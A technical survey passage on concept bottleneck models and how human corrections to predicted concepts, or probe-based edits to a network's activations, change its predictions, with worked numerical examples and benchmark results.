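De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *V-CEM*, change the vector that an intervention inserts. For every concept, their model learns two vectors, μ⁺ for present and μ⁻ for absent, that are the same for all inputs. Without an intervention, the network still computes each concept's vector from the input, as a CEM does. Training adds a penalty that grows with the squared distance between that vector and μ⁺ if the concept is present, or μ⁻ if it is absent. This keeps the computed vectors close to the fixed ones, so the label predictor trains on vectors similar to those an intervention inserts. When a user intervenes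 on a concept, μ⁺ or μ⁻ replaces the computed vector, and nothing from the input remains in that concept's vector.

More precisely, the network outputs a normal distribution over vectors, and the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between it and a unit-variance normal distribution centred on μ⁺ or μ⁻. When the penalty's weight is zero, the vectors are as unconstrained as in a CEM. At high weights, they hardly vary with the input, and the model behaves like a plain CBM. De Santis and colleagues use a weight of 0.05.

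On normal inputs, without corrections, V-CEM lost little or nothing compared with a CEM. The CBM here has a two-layer label predictor:

| Accuracy | CBM | CEM | V-CEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit, odd or even | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| Sum of two handwritten digits | 68.6% | 69.8% | 73.1% |
| Celebrity faces | 51.0% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Restaurant reviews | 72.5% | 80.1% | 79.6% |
| Film reviews | 86.5% | 86.8% | 87.9% |

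To test corrections on unfamiliar inputs, De Santis and colleagues mixed random noise ε into the input x, giving x̃ = (1 − θ)x + θε, and then corrected a growing share of the wrong concepts. The corrections barely changed CEM's accuracy, while V-CEM responded to them about as well as a plain CBM did.

This is close to the best case for V-CEM. At θ = 1 nothing is left of the input, so any accuracy a model regains must come from the corrections, and a design that discards the input loses nothing. But an X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner would still contain a lot of useful information. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of shift, noise, and that V-CEM can't flag which inputs are unusual enough to need a person's attention.

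### Penalising surplus information

Another line of work tries to remove unrelated information from the concept values themselves. Almudévar and colleagues observe that a unit trained to predict a concept can also encode other things about the input. In the worst case, a single unit could encode the entire image and still satisfy the concept loss.

Their "minimal" CBM adds a penalty that pulls each unit towards a fixed target. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The closer the unit stays to its target, the less other information it can carry. The fixed targets also avoid the infinite logit, because a user corrects a concept by setting its unit to +3 or −3, without having to pick a percentile.

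Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, apply a looser penalty to the concept layer as a whole. Training maximises

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β I(X; C)

Here C stands for the predicted concepts and Z for the features from which the network computes them. The first two terms reward concepts that fit those features and predict the answer. The last term penalizes each bit of information about the input, with weight β, and is meant to make the concept layer keep only the information it needs. The penalty requires no new architecture, so Galliamov and colleagues could add it to several existing designs.

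Accuracy without corrections mostly rose. For a jointly trained CBM, it rose from 70.8% to 72.7% on birds and from 79.7% to as much as 86.0% on everyday objects. On animal photos, the changes were small and sometimes negative.

The effect on interventions looks bigger. Galliamov and colleagues corrected random groups of concepts and averaged the accuracy over the number of groups corrected. On birds this score was 54.4 without the penalty and 65.6 with it, and on animals it was 84.8 and 91.5. The unpenalised model's accuracy dipped partway through the corrections, while the penalised model's kept rising. They then replaced some of the bird concepts with random ones. The penalty still helped with 32 random concepts (46.1 without it, 52.9 with it), but the advantage was gone with 64 (32.1 and 30.5), as one would hope, since correcting a meaningless concept shouldn't help.

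The penalised bird model's score of 65.6 is lower than the 72.7% accuracy it reached with no corrections, which can't be right if every correction raised its accuracy. Either the two experiments differ or the numbers are on different scales, so the scores are safer for comparing the models with each other than for judging how much a correction helps.

The explanation for the improvement is also less certain than the improvement itself. Galliamov and colleagues estimate that plain CBMs retained less information about the input than the penalised versions did. They argue that plain CBMs compress indiscriminately and lose useful information along with the noise. They may be right, but then the penalty isn't simply reducing information about the input, as the formula suggests. Their results also showed no clear pattern across the six values of β they tried.

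### Robots with known rules

With real datasets, it is hard to tell whether an intervention helps less than expected because of the model, the concept list or the labels. Skirzyński and colleagues avoid this problem by using synthetic data. Their model sorts cartoon robots into two fictional types, "Glorps" and "Drents". Because they wrote the rule that assigns the types, they know exactly which body parts determine a robot's type.

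An ordinary network classified 88% of the robots correctly. A CBM with the concepts from the rule classified 84.5% correctly. Its accuracy rose to 91.8% with at most one correction per robot, and to 92.0% when all concepts were corrected. Nearly all of the gain came from the first correction because the images were so coarse that the encoder could only guess whether a robot had knees.

They then made the concept list slightly wrong, as could easily happen in practice. The rule depends on whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat, but annotators who had seen a limited sample might instead list the six specific foot shapes in it. In the test set, 40% of robots have some other foot shape. For these robots, all six foot concepts are correctly marked absent, and nothing on the list records whether the feet are pointy. With every concept corrected, the CBM was right on 77% of these robots and 92%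 of the others. Its overall accuracy was 85.7%, still below that of the ordinary network.

CEMs and related models could in principle extract the foot shape from the image, but none of them beat the ordinary network on this list either. The CEM encoded the foot shape, but in an unusable form. When Skirzyński and colleagues trained a probe (a small model that predicts a property from the network's activations) on robots with the new foot shapes, it distinguished pointy feet from flat ones with 99% accuracy. When they trained it on the familiar shapes, the only ones the CEM's label predictor had learned from, its accuracy on the new shapes ranged from 30% to 90%.

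Corrections failed in ProbCBM, a different design that corrects a concept by replacing the vector computed from the image with a fixed one for "present" or "absent". For knees, which the encoder couldn't detect, training had made the two fixed vectors nearly identical, so the correction discarded information from the image and added almost none. This failure is relevant to V-CEM, which also uses fixed vectors, although De Santis and colleagues report that its accuracy held steady when they corrected concepts on normal inputs.

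The robot experiments also show that the gain from corrections depends heavily on which concepts the corrector gets right. Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who is correct 80% of the time on every concept, and compared it with a language model that was also right about 80% of the time overall. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, and the language model's only 11%. The language model's accuracy was about chance on knees, the concept that most needed correcting. Swapping the two sets of answers for knees alone also swapped the gains. Having the expert review more concepts could also reduce accuracy, which was 88.6% when the expert corrected at most one concept per robot and 86.0% when the expert reviewed all of them.

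Koh and colleagues' warning about accuracy also applies here. In one experiment, Skirzyński and colleagues prevented the label predictor from treating knees as evidence that a robot wasn't a Glorp, a constraint that might seem sensible to someone who didn't know the true rule. This made the model ignore knees. Its accuracy before corrections rose because it no longer relied on a guess about them. But correcting every concept raised its accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unconstrained model, which ended up more accurate.

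Automatically generated concepts did worst. For a CBM whose concepts came from a language model, perfect corrections lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 64.1%. Skirzyński and colleagues found a similar drop when they simply rounded each predicted concept to 0 or 1. Rounding corrected nothing, so the drop must have come from losing the exact predicted values, which carried extra information about the image (leakage).

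Their other benchmark deducts the user's effort from the score. The model checks whether a completed Sudoku board is valid, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. It answers only when it is confident enough to meet a 99% accuracy target, and hands the remaining boards to a person, who can verify some of the concepts and let the model try again. The score is the share of boards the model answers minus the average share of concepts the person had to verify.

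An ordinary network scored 2.6%, because it was almost never confident enough to answer. A CBM scored 79.8% with no help, 81.9% when the person verified up to three concepts per deferred board, and 74.5% when the person verified all 27. The differences between the CBM's scores are small compared with the variation between training runs. Even with all 27 concepts verified, the CBM declined to answer a sizeable share of the deferred boards, because its learned label predictor remained unsure about boards that break only a few of the rules. The person would already know the answer for those boards after checking every row, column and block.

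## Choosing what to correct, and training models to use corrections

A person could check all 27 concepts of a Sudoku board, but the bird model has 112, and few users would check them all for every photo. The order of checking therefore matters, and researchers have studied rules for choosing it. They have also changed the models so that a correction has a larger effect or carries over to other concepts and images.

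### Rules for choosing the next concept

Shin and colleagues give each concept i a score sᵢ, and the user checks the highest-scoring concepts first. Here ĉᵢ is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and ŷ is the model's set of probabilities for the possible answers. H is entropy, which is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

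- **Random:** sᵢ is a random number.
- **Most uncertain concept:** sᵢ = H(ĉᵢ), which is highest at ĉᵢ = 0.5.
- **Largest contribution:** sᵢ = Σⱼ |ĉᵢ ∂gⱼ/∂ĉᵢ|, where gⱼ is the label predictor's output for answer j.
- **Expected change in the prediction:** sᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) D(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ D(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ), where ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the predictions after setting the concept to absent and to present.

Another rule favours the concept expected to reduce uncertainty about the answer most, measured by H(ŷ) − (1 − ĉᵢ) H(ŷ₀) − ĉᵢ H(ŷ₁). The paper prints this formula with the opposite sign, which would put the least useful concept first. Shin and colleagues also test an ideal rule, sᵢ = |ĉᵢ − cᵢ|, which is unusable in practice because it requires the true value cᵢ.

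A model might compute the probability of severe arthritis as σ(spur + 4 × narrowing − 3). If it predicts 0.5 for spur and 0.8 for narrowing in one knee, it gives a 67% probability of severe arthritis.

| Concept | Predicted | "Severe" if absent | "Severe" if present | Uncertainty | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spur | 0.5 | 55% | 77% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Narrowing | 0.8 | 8% | 82% | 0.50 | 0.20 |

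The uncertainty rule picks spur because the model is highly uncertain whether there is one. The expected-change rule picks narrowing because, although the model is probably right about it, a mistake would change the answer.

Neither rule is good at finding confident mistakes. If the model gives a probability of 0.02 to a spur that is present, its uncertainty is low, so the uncertainty rule gives the spur a low score. The contribution rule does even worse here because it multiplies by ĉᵢ, which makes the score for a missed finding close to zero however much the finding matters.

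These scores also leave out how long each concept takes to check. For the Sudoku benchmark, Skirzyński and colleagues scored each concept as ĉᵢ(1 − ĉᵢ) × |p₁ − p₀| / costᵢ, where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of the answer with the concept present and absent, and costᵢ is the time needed to check it. If both concepts take equally long to check, narrowing scores 0.119 and spur 0.055. If narrowing took more than about 2.2 times as long, spur would score higher.

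### How much the order matters

According to Shin and colleagues, correcting concepts in an informed order can reduce the task error to less than a tenth of what a random order gives with the same number of corrections. This ratio probably overstates the practical difference, because correcting every concept brings the error on birds to zero, and the ratio can become very large as the better order's error approaches zero. After 20 corrections, the random order had lowered the error by less than 4 percentage points and the uncertainty rule by more than 16. Halving the error still took far fewer corrections with the uncertainty rule (12) than in random order (43).

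The gains were smaller on SkinCon, a dataset of skin images, where the expected-change rule did best. The error stayed around 29% even with every concept corrected, and changing the order of corrections cannot lower that figure.

Correcting related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, reduces the rules' advantage over random order. Halving the error then took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 with the uncertainty rule. The contribution rule no longer beat random order, perhaps because averaging the scores within a group hides the concepts that matter. For the same number of corrected concepts, correcting groups also helped less than correcting single concepts, since concepts in one group tend to carry overlapping information. But a user who sees that a wing is black has also ruled out the other wing colours, so correcting a group may take little more effort than correcting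 a single concept.

Shin and colleagues got better results when they set one limit on corrections for a whole batch of images than when they gave every image the same number. A hospital could use a batch limit to spend more of a radiologist's time on the difficult scans.

The expected-change rule needs 2k + 2 runs of the label predictor for k concepts, or 226 for the birds, while the uncertainty rule needs one. This difference hardly matters if an expert's time costs far more than running a small network. The ranking of the rules also changes with the data, which is a more serious problem. In synthetic tests, the rule based on uncertainty about the answer did worse than random choice when no two classes had similar concepts, but better than every rule except the ideal one when classes came in clusters of ten similar ones.

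The order in which concepts are corrected can also be the same for all images. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ranks concepts in advance, favouring those that are relevant to the answer and don't duplicate concepts higher on the list. On celebrity photos with 40 attributes, three corrections gave near-perfect accuracy.

All these results come from simulated users who enter the dataset's labels, and for birds those labels describe the species' majority. Shin and colleagues give the example of black terns, most of which have black underparts in the dataset. For a tern with white underparts, the simulated user enters "black", and this helps the model name the species. A real user who enters "white" may get the wrong answer. (Entering zero for a part that is out of view is a separate mistake, which also raised the error.)

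Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, rank concepts by potential gain:

gainᵢ = |∂g/∂ĉᵢ| × |cᵢ* − ĉᵢ|

The first factor is how strongly the answer depends on the concept, and the second is how far the prediction is from its target value cᵢ*. On birds, skin lesions and everyday objects, ranking concepts by both factors fixed wrong answers with fewer edits than ranking them by their weights alone. However, the test took the target values from what the classifier associates with the true class, and someone who knew that class would not need to correct concepts to find it. The ranking is more useful for explaining errors, because it identifies a few concept changes that would have produced the right answer.

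In real use, the true value cᵢ is unknown, so the rule would have to average over it. If the concept is present with probability ĉᵢ, the average of |cᵢ − ĉᵢ| is 2ĉᵢ(1 − ĉᵢ). For a linear predictor, the average potential gain is then twice the score that Skirzyński and colleagues use when costs are equal, so the two rules rank the concepts in the same order.

### Training on simulated corrections

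Making corrections in a good order can't help much if the label predictor responds poorly to them. RandInt, the training step that prepares concept embedding models (CEMs) for corrections, penalises a wrong answer equally whether the model has received one correction or ten.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, replace this step in their model, IntCEM. Besides the usual parts of a CEM, it has a policy, a small network that reads the current concept vectors and the list of concepts already corrected. It outputs a probability for each concept that could come next. Each training step works as follows:

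1. Set each concept to its true value with a probability of 25%, and compute the answer.
2. Draw a number of further corrections, T. The upper limit on T varies between 2 and 6 over the course of training.
3. Sample the next concept from the policy, set it to its true value, and repeat until there are T new corrections.
4. Compute the answer again and penalise errors at both points.

The penalty is

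[CE(start) + γᵀ CE(end)] / (1 + γᵀ)

where CE is the cross-entropy, a standard loss for wrong answers, and γ is 1.1. After five further corrections, an error counts about 1.6 times as much as it did at the start.

The policy learns to imitate an oracle called Skyline. At each step, Skyline tries the true value of every concept and picks the concept that most raises the probability of the right answer. Training penalises the policy for choosing a different one. The oracle needs the true concept values and the right answer, which are both available during training.

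Without corrections, IntCEM was about as accurate as a CEM on birds (78.0% against 79.0%) and reached up to 38.1% against 31.0% on celebrity photos. Corrections also improved IntCEM more. With enough of them, an IntCEM corrected in random order was more accurate than a CEM corrected in Skyline's order, so in these experiments preparing the model for corrections could matter more than choosing them well. The learned policy still matched or beat a leading selection rule and ran up to twice as fast, and models trained on its sequences did better than models trained on random sequences.

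The training assumes that every correction is true. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that this training makes the model more receptive to any correction, including a malicious one.

### Reusing a correction on similar images

With all these methods, if the model makes the same mistake on the next image, the user has to correct it again.

In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024) add a memory to the model and call the result CB2M. When a user corrects the concepts predicted for an image, CB2M stores the correction with the image's encoding (the activations that enter the last layer of the concept encoder). For a new image, it finds the nearest stored encoding and automatically applies the associated correction if the distance is below a threshold. Steinmann and colleagues set the threshold as high as they can without lowering overall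 accuracy.

They compared this with fine-tuning, which means training the network further on the same corrections:

| Accuracy | No memory | CB2M | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, altered photos | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Odd or even digits, few 9s in training | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Odd or even digits, misleading colours in training | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

The bird test is easy for a memory because the altered photos are blurred, noisy or recoloured copies of the images it stores corrections for. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 88.7% on the copies that the system matched to a stored mistake, but the overall gain was much smaller because most images had no match.

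Fine-tuning did better in two of the three tests, but people can inspect CB2M's memory and delete a wrong correction without retraining anything. Until someone deletes it, a wrong correction affects every similar image, so CB2M's corrections are less confined to individual cases than activation edits normally are.

The system can also use the memory to select images for a person to correct, choosing new images that are close to several known mistakes. On bird images, correcting the selected images achieved 75.5% of the possible improvement, compared with 70.1% for correcting images on which the model had low confidence in its answer. Steinmann and colleagues then combined this selection method with the expected-change rule and found that correcting 10 of the 28 concept groups gave about 60% of the maximum gain.

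### Passing a correction on to other concepts

If a user tells a standard concept bottleneck model that a bird is mainly yellow, the predicted probability of a yellow crown stays where it was. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, make the second prediction depend on the first. Their network predicts a normal distribution over all the concept logits, with a mean μ for each concept and a covariance Σ for each pair. When a user corrects concept i to the logit ηᵢ′, the mean of every other concept j becomes

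μⱼ′ = μⱼ + (Σⱼᵢ / Σᵢᵢ)(ηᵢ′ − μᵢ)

Suppose the mean logit is −1 for "mainly yellow" and −0.5 for "yellow crown", both variances are 1, and the covariance is 0.8. The user enters "mainly yellow" and the software sets its logit to 2, a shift of 3. The mean logit for "yellow crown" rises to −0.5 + 0.8 × 3 = 1.9, and the corresponding probability rises from 38% to 87%. With several corrections, the same formula uses matrices.

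The choice of ηᵢ′ matters more here than in an ordinary model. Koh and colleagues' percentile rule might set "present" to a logit of 2.2. If the model had already predicted 3, confirming that the bird is yellow would lower the logit and make a yellow crown less likely. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore allow only shifts in the direction of the correction, and keep them within the region that holds 99% of the predicted distribution. These limits may not be necessary for task accuracy. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which adds covariances to an already trained model, found that setting concepts to 0 or 1 usually gave the best task accuracy or close to it. The confidence region more often improved concept accuracy.

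Stochastic models did about as well as others before corrections and improved faster with the first few. The comparison with CEMs is less informative, because Vandenhirtz and colleagues trained them without RandInt to avoid specially preparing any model for corrections. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) indicates the size of the gain. Averaged over the number of corrections, accuracy on birds was 96.2% for a model that ignores correlations, 97.7% for a stochastic one and 99.3% for the paper's own model, which computes the joint distribution of the concepts exactly. All three used the rule that reduces uncertainty about the answer.

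*Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Weng and colleagues, 2025) connects the concepts in a learned graph, with connection strengths that are the same for every image. In each of three layers, every concept's value becomes a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of its own value and its neighbours' values, so correcting one concept also changes others before the label predictor runs. When the uncertainty rule chose which concepts to correct, corrections raised accuracy more with the graph than without it.

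According to their formula, the corrected concept's value also mixes with its neighbours' values, so the label predictor never receives exactly what the user entered. This may explain why corrupting well-connected concepts did less damage than corrupting isolated ones. The mixing would also weaken a true correction that goes against the usual pattern, such as a black crown on a yellow bird.

Some concepts form a hierarchy, such as "beagle" under "dog". *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model that passes edits down such a hierarchy. Suppressing wrongly active concepts in this model fixed 19% more wrong answers than doing so in a comparable model without a hierarchy.

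*LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) changes how the label predictor combines concepts. It adds a layer of units that each apply a learned logic gate to a pair of concepts. For instance, "exactly one of a and b" becomes a + b − 2ab, which works for probabilities as well as for zeros and ones. A linear layer then predicts the label from the units' outputs. An intervention replaces a unit's output with the gate's result for the true concept values.

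They corrected the most misleading unit and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose, averaged over the samples that the correction fixed. For models without gates, they corrected two concepts to keep the comparison fair. The average rise was 0.52 with logic gates, 0.21 for a plain model with a linear label predictor, and 0.12 with a multilayer label predictor, so extra flexibility alone doesn't explain the gain from logic gates. (In Koh and colleagues' X-ray experiments, by contrast, corrections worked better with a three-layer predictor than with a linear one.) Finding the most misleading unit requires the true values, so these figures measure the response to an ideal correction, and a user without those values would probably gain less.

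### When the person may be wrong

Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, include the person's mistakes in training. The other methods treat every answer as true, and most count all questions as equally expensive:

| Method | The person's answer | Cost of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rules, Shin and colleagues | Always right | Same for every concept, plus computing time |
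| Sudoku rule, Skirzyński and colleagues | Always right | Set for each concept |
| Potential gain, Zhang and colleagues | Right, and the true class is known | One per edit |
| IntCEM, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues | Always right | No price, but a training setting favours early gains |
| CB2M, Steinmann and colleagues | Right, and valid for similar images | Paid once, then reused |
| Stochastic models, Vandenhirtz and colleagues | Always right | Same for every concept |
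| Graph models, Xu and colleagues | Always right | Same for every concept |
| Logic gates, Vemuri and colleagues | Always right | One gate counts as two concepts |
| Deferral, Pugnana and colleagues | Sometimes wrong | One price λ for concepts and final answers |

In the deferral model, each concept predictor has an extra output that means "leave this one to the expert". The final answer has one too. The training objective charges 1 for a wrong prediction, and λ for a question plus 1 if the expert's answer is wrong. It is therefore worth deferring when

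λ + P(expert wrong) < P(model wrong)

Suppose the model is 70% sure of a concept and the expert is right 80% of the time. If deferring to the expert adds a penalty of λ = 0.05, its expected loss is 0.25, which is less than the model's 0.30. At λ = 0.15, the expected loss of deferring rises to 0.35, so the model should keep its own prediction. Training needs examples of the expert's answers so that the model can learn where the expert tends to go wrong.

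Pugnana and colleagues tested this on everyday objects, using a concept list that can't distinguish a deer from a cat. With no penalty for asking a person, accuracy was 98.4% when the model could defer both concepts and final answers, and 90.7% when it could defer only concepts. Deferring final answers helps because a person can name the animal even when the list lacks the concept needed to identify it.

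The experiment on birds simulated experts who make mistakes about the concepts, based on how unsure the dataset's annotators had been. Deferring concepts to these experts did not improve task accuracy. For one photo of a sparrow, the model deferred five of the 112 concepts, and the expert's answers led it to the right species although some of them were wrong.

Pugnana and colleagues note that a concept should usually take less effort to check than the final answer, but they leave separate penalties for the two to future work. Their objective also counts every wrong concept equally, whether or not it affects the answer. In the arthritis example, with an expert who is right 90% of the time and λ = 0.15, deferring a concept has an expected loss of 0.25. The model has a 50% chance of being wrong about the spur and a 20% chance of being wrong about narrowing. It would therefore defer the spur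 and keep its own prediction for narrowing, even though narrowing is the concept that could overturn the grade.

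## Editing an ordinary network's activations through a probe

Most networks have no layer of named concepts to correct. The activations of an ordinary X-ray classifier may carry information about a bone spur, but that information is usually spread over many units, so a doctor has no single unit to set to "present". Laguna and colleagues train a probe to predict concepts from the activations, then change the activations until the probe's predictions match the concept values the user entered.

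### The three steps

The method requires a trained network, split into h and g, and a small set of examples with concept labels. The network's training set doesn't need concept labels, and the method doesn't change the network's weights.

1. Run the labelled examples through h, and train a probe q to predict the concepts c from the activations z = h(x).
2. For a new input, take the user's concept values c′ and search for the activations z′ that minimise λ·L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′).
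3. Run the rest of the network on z′ to get the new answer, g(z′).

L measures how far the probe's output for z′ is from c′, and d is a distance, usually Euclidean. Ideally z′ would be the point closest to z at which the probe outputs exactly c′, but the weighted sum is easier to optimise. λ sets how far the search will move the activations to bring the probe's output closer to c′. With a low λ, z′ stays close to z and the output may still differ from c′. With a high λ, the output matches c′, but z′ may be unlike any activations that g received in training.

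If the user corrects only some concepts, c′ contains the probe's original predictions for the others, so the search is meant to leave those predictions unchanged.

### The same edit with two label predictors

Suppose a layer has two activations, z = (1, 0), and the probe's weights for "spur" are (−2, 1). The logit is −2, a probability of 12%. The user sees a spur, so we want the smallest change to z that raises the logit to +2, a probability of 88%.

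The logit rises fastest along the probe's own weights, so the shortest route is a multiple of (−2, 1). Each full step of (−2, 1) raises the logit by (−2)² + 1² = 5. We need a rise of 4, so we take 0.8 of a step:

z′ = (1, 0) + 0.8 × (−2, 1) = (−0.6, 0.8)

If the label predictor has weights (−1, 1), its score moves from −1 to 1.4. If it has weights (1, 2), its score stays at 1, since −0.6 + 1.6 = 1, because the edit moves the activations along (−2, 1), which is at right angles to (1, 2). The probe now detects a spur in both cases. An edit can therefore change the probe's result without changing the network's output when the network does not use the direction the probe reads.

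Here is the edit for several values of λ, with cross-entropy as L and Euclidean distance as d:

| λ | z′ | Probe's probability of a spur | Score with weights (−1, 1) | Score with weights (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | (1, 0) | 12% | −1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | (0.29, 0.35) | 44% | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1.6 | (−0.18, 0.59) | 72% | 0.77 | 1 |
| 3.2 | (−0.53, 0.76) | 86% | 1.29 | 1 |

When λ is below about 0.51, z doesn't move, because the gain in agreement never outweighs the distance moved. Reaching 88% takes a λ of about 3.75. These values depend on the scale of the activations and of the probe's weights, so a λ that works well for one network may not suit another. No value of λ helps with the second label predictor.

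### Results on networks that were not fine-tuned

Laguna and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data, with 1,500 input numbers and 30 yes-or-no concepts per case. In one version, the concepts fully determined the answer. In the other, the answer also depended on 90 concepts that had no labels. The corrections always used the concepts' true values.

Editing through a linear probe improved the ordinary network's predictions. When the concepts were complete, the same corrections improved a CBM's predictions considerably more, perhaps partly because the probe predicted the concepts poorly. Its AUROC, the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.716, compared with 0.837 for the CBM's concept predictions. When the concepts were incomplete, the ordinary network did better than the CBM, since its activations can still carry information about the unlabelled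 concepts.

The animal data consist of 37,322 photos of 50 species, with 85 attributes. In one example, the network mistakes a grizzly bear for an otter, and editing a few attributes, such as "fierce" and "timid", corrects the answer. Other edits change a correctly classified grizzly into a polar bear. Corrections improved the network's predictions overall, but this is an easy test because the network's AUROC was 0.996 before any edit and the attribute labels describe whole species, as in the bird data. Edits also helped on birds and everyday objects, but not on chest X-rays.

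Laguna and colleagues then varied the procedure:

- **λ.** Higher values, up to 3.2, made corrections more effective on both datasets. That is what we'd expect when every correction is true, and a high λ would presumably make a user's mistakes more damaging too.
- **Probe type.** A probe with one hidden layer worked better than a linear one on both datasets.
- **Concept order.** Correcting the most uncertain concepts first helped on the animal photos. It made no difference on the synthetic data, where all concepts are about equally hard to predict and equally useful.
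- **Distance.** With cosine distance, corrections helped less on the synthetic data and slightly lowered the AUROC on animals. One possible reason is that cosine distance ignores a vector's length. In the toy example, shrinking z almost to zero would cost nothing and would bring the logit from −2 to nearly 0, while erasing everything else in z.

A high λ has benefits, but it risks giving g unusual inputs. Laguna and colleagues plotted the activations on the synthetic data along their two main directions of variation. At λ = 0.2 the edited activations mostly stayed among the original ones, but at 0.4 many lay outside them. The main experiments used 0.8, so g probably received unusual inputs much of the time. The predictions still improved, but I wouldn't assume the same for a network where nobody has tested it.

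The advantage of nonlinear probes may also depend on the layer. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) edited the activations of the language model BERT as it chose verbs for sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door". They changed the subject from singular to plural, then used separately trained probes to measure completeness (how fully the subject's number changed) and selectivity (how little the edit disturbed the number of the other noun, "keys"). In the last layer, a linear method scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity, while three nonlinear methods scored 0.73 to 0.89 for completeness and only 0.37 to 0.40 for selectivity. In the first nine of the twelve layers, the nonlinear methods balanced the two better. Laguna and colleagues measured how much the answers improved, which doesn't reveal such side effects.

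### Directions that read well and directions that change the output

The label predictor with weights (1, 2) is an extreme case, but a milder mismatch seems to be common in language models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The directions ranged from a discriminant, which is designed to separate the two classes as cleanly as possible, to the mean difference, which is the average activation for one class minus the average for the other. To compare their effects fairly, they added each direction at a strength that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best directions for changing the output were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for reading the concept were.

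The two differ because a good probe gives little weight to activations that vary a lot within each class, since they would make its reading noisy. The rest of the network may still rely on those activations.

This also matters for the choice of d. Suppose the second activation in the toy example usually varies twice as much as the first, and d measures each activation's change relative to its usual variation. The smallest edit that makes the logit +2 then gives z′ = (0, 2), and the score with weights (1, 2) rises from 1 to 4. More generally, if the probe is an exact discriminant and d is scaled by the variation within classes, the smallest edit runs along the mean difference. Laguna and colleagues tried only Euclidean and cosine distance, so their results may understate how well the method can work with a better-suited distance.

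Another remedy is to restrict the probe to directions that strongly affect the output. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) estimated how much a language model's output changes after a small step in each direction. The sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or about 1% of the dimensions. These directions changed with the text. Linear probes trained only on sensitive directions were 17% to 118% better than ordinary probes at changing the output, and only 3% worse at detecting the concept.

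Adding the mean difference can fail too. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked a small model, Gemma 2 2B, about real places and invented ones such as "Norlandia". A probe on the activations distinguished the two perfectly. But when they added the mean difference between the two sets of activations, the model declined fewer questions and made up more answers.

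Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, edit activations without a probe. To turn "The key is" into "The key are", they compute which change in the activations most raises the score of "are" relative to "is", and take small steps in that direction. The output responds to this direction by construction. However, the user has to specify the output, whereas with a probe they can specify a fact and let the network compute the output from it. A successful edit is also weaker evidence about how the model works, because pushing directly towards "are" could succeed even if the model made no use of the subject's number.

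### Redundant copies and dropout probes

An edit sometimes fails even though the network uses the concept. If two units carry the same information, the probe may learn to read one while g uses the other. The edit then changes only the unit that g does not use.

*Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with dropout, which sets a random share of the activations to zero in each training step. A probe trained this way can't depend on only one copy, so it learns to read both, and an edit through it changes both. Dropout is off during the edit. The procedure predates the one by Laguna and colleagues and has no distance term. It starts from z and takes small steps that reduce the probe's loss, stopping after a fixed number of steps or once the loss is below 0.001. The limit on steps serves roughly the same purpose as λ.

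They tested it on an image classifier and on simulated agents with faulty perception, using the true state of each image or simulation as the correction:

| Task | Information supplied | Success without edits | Success with edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify images into ten classes | Animal or vehicle | 51% | 53%, or 54% with dropout |
| Cross a junction without colliding | Whether another car is near | 86% | Over 99% |
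| Parent finds a lost child on a grid | The child's true location | 0% | Nearly 80% |
| The same, with a parent that can't detect obstacles | The child's location and the obstacles | 0% | 72% |

The gain for the classifier is small, and someone who knows that a photo shows an animal could use that information more simply by ignoring the vehicle classes in the output. The grid task makes a better case for editing activations. The child can't move, and has to communicate its location to the parent through messages that the two networks developed during training. After the edit corrected the child's activations, the networks handled communication and navigation, so nobody had to decode the messages or plan the route.

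At the junction, dropout rates from 0 to 0.8 worked equally well, while 0.9 lowered success to 94%. On the grid, high rates often helped, but low rates seemed to do harm when the edits covered only the first one or two time steps.

The case for dropout is stronger in language models. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, split BERT's activations into halves and estimated how much information each half held about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure. The halves held 2.2 and 2.6 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits), and the whole held 2.7, so most of the information was in both halves.

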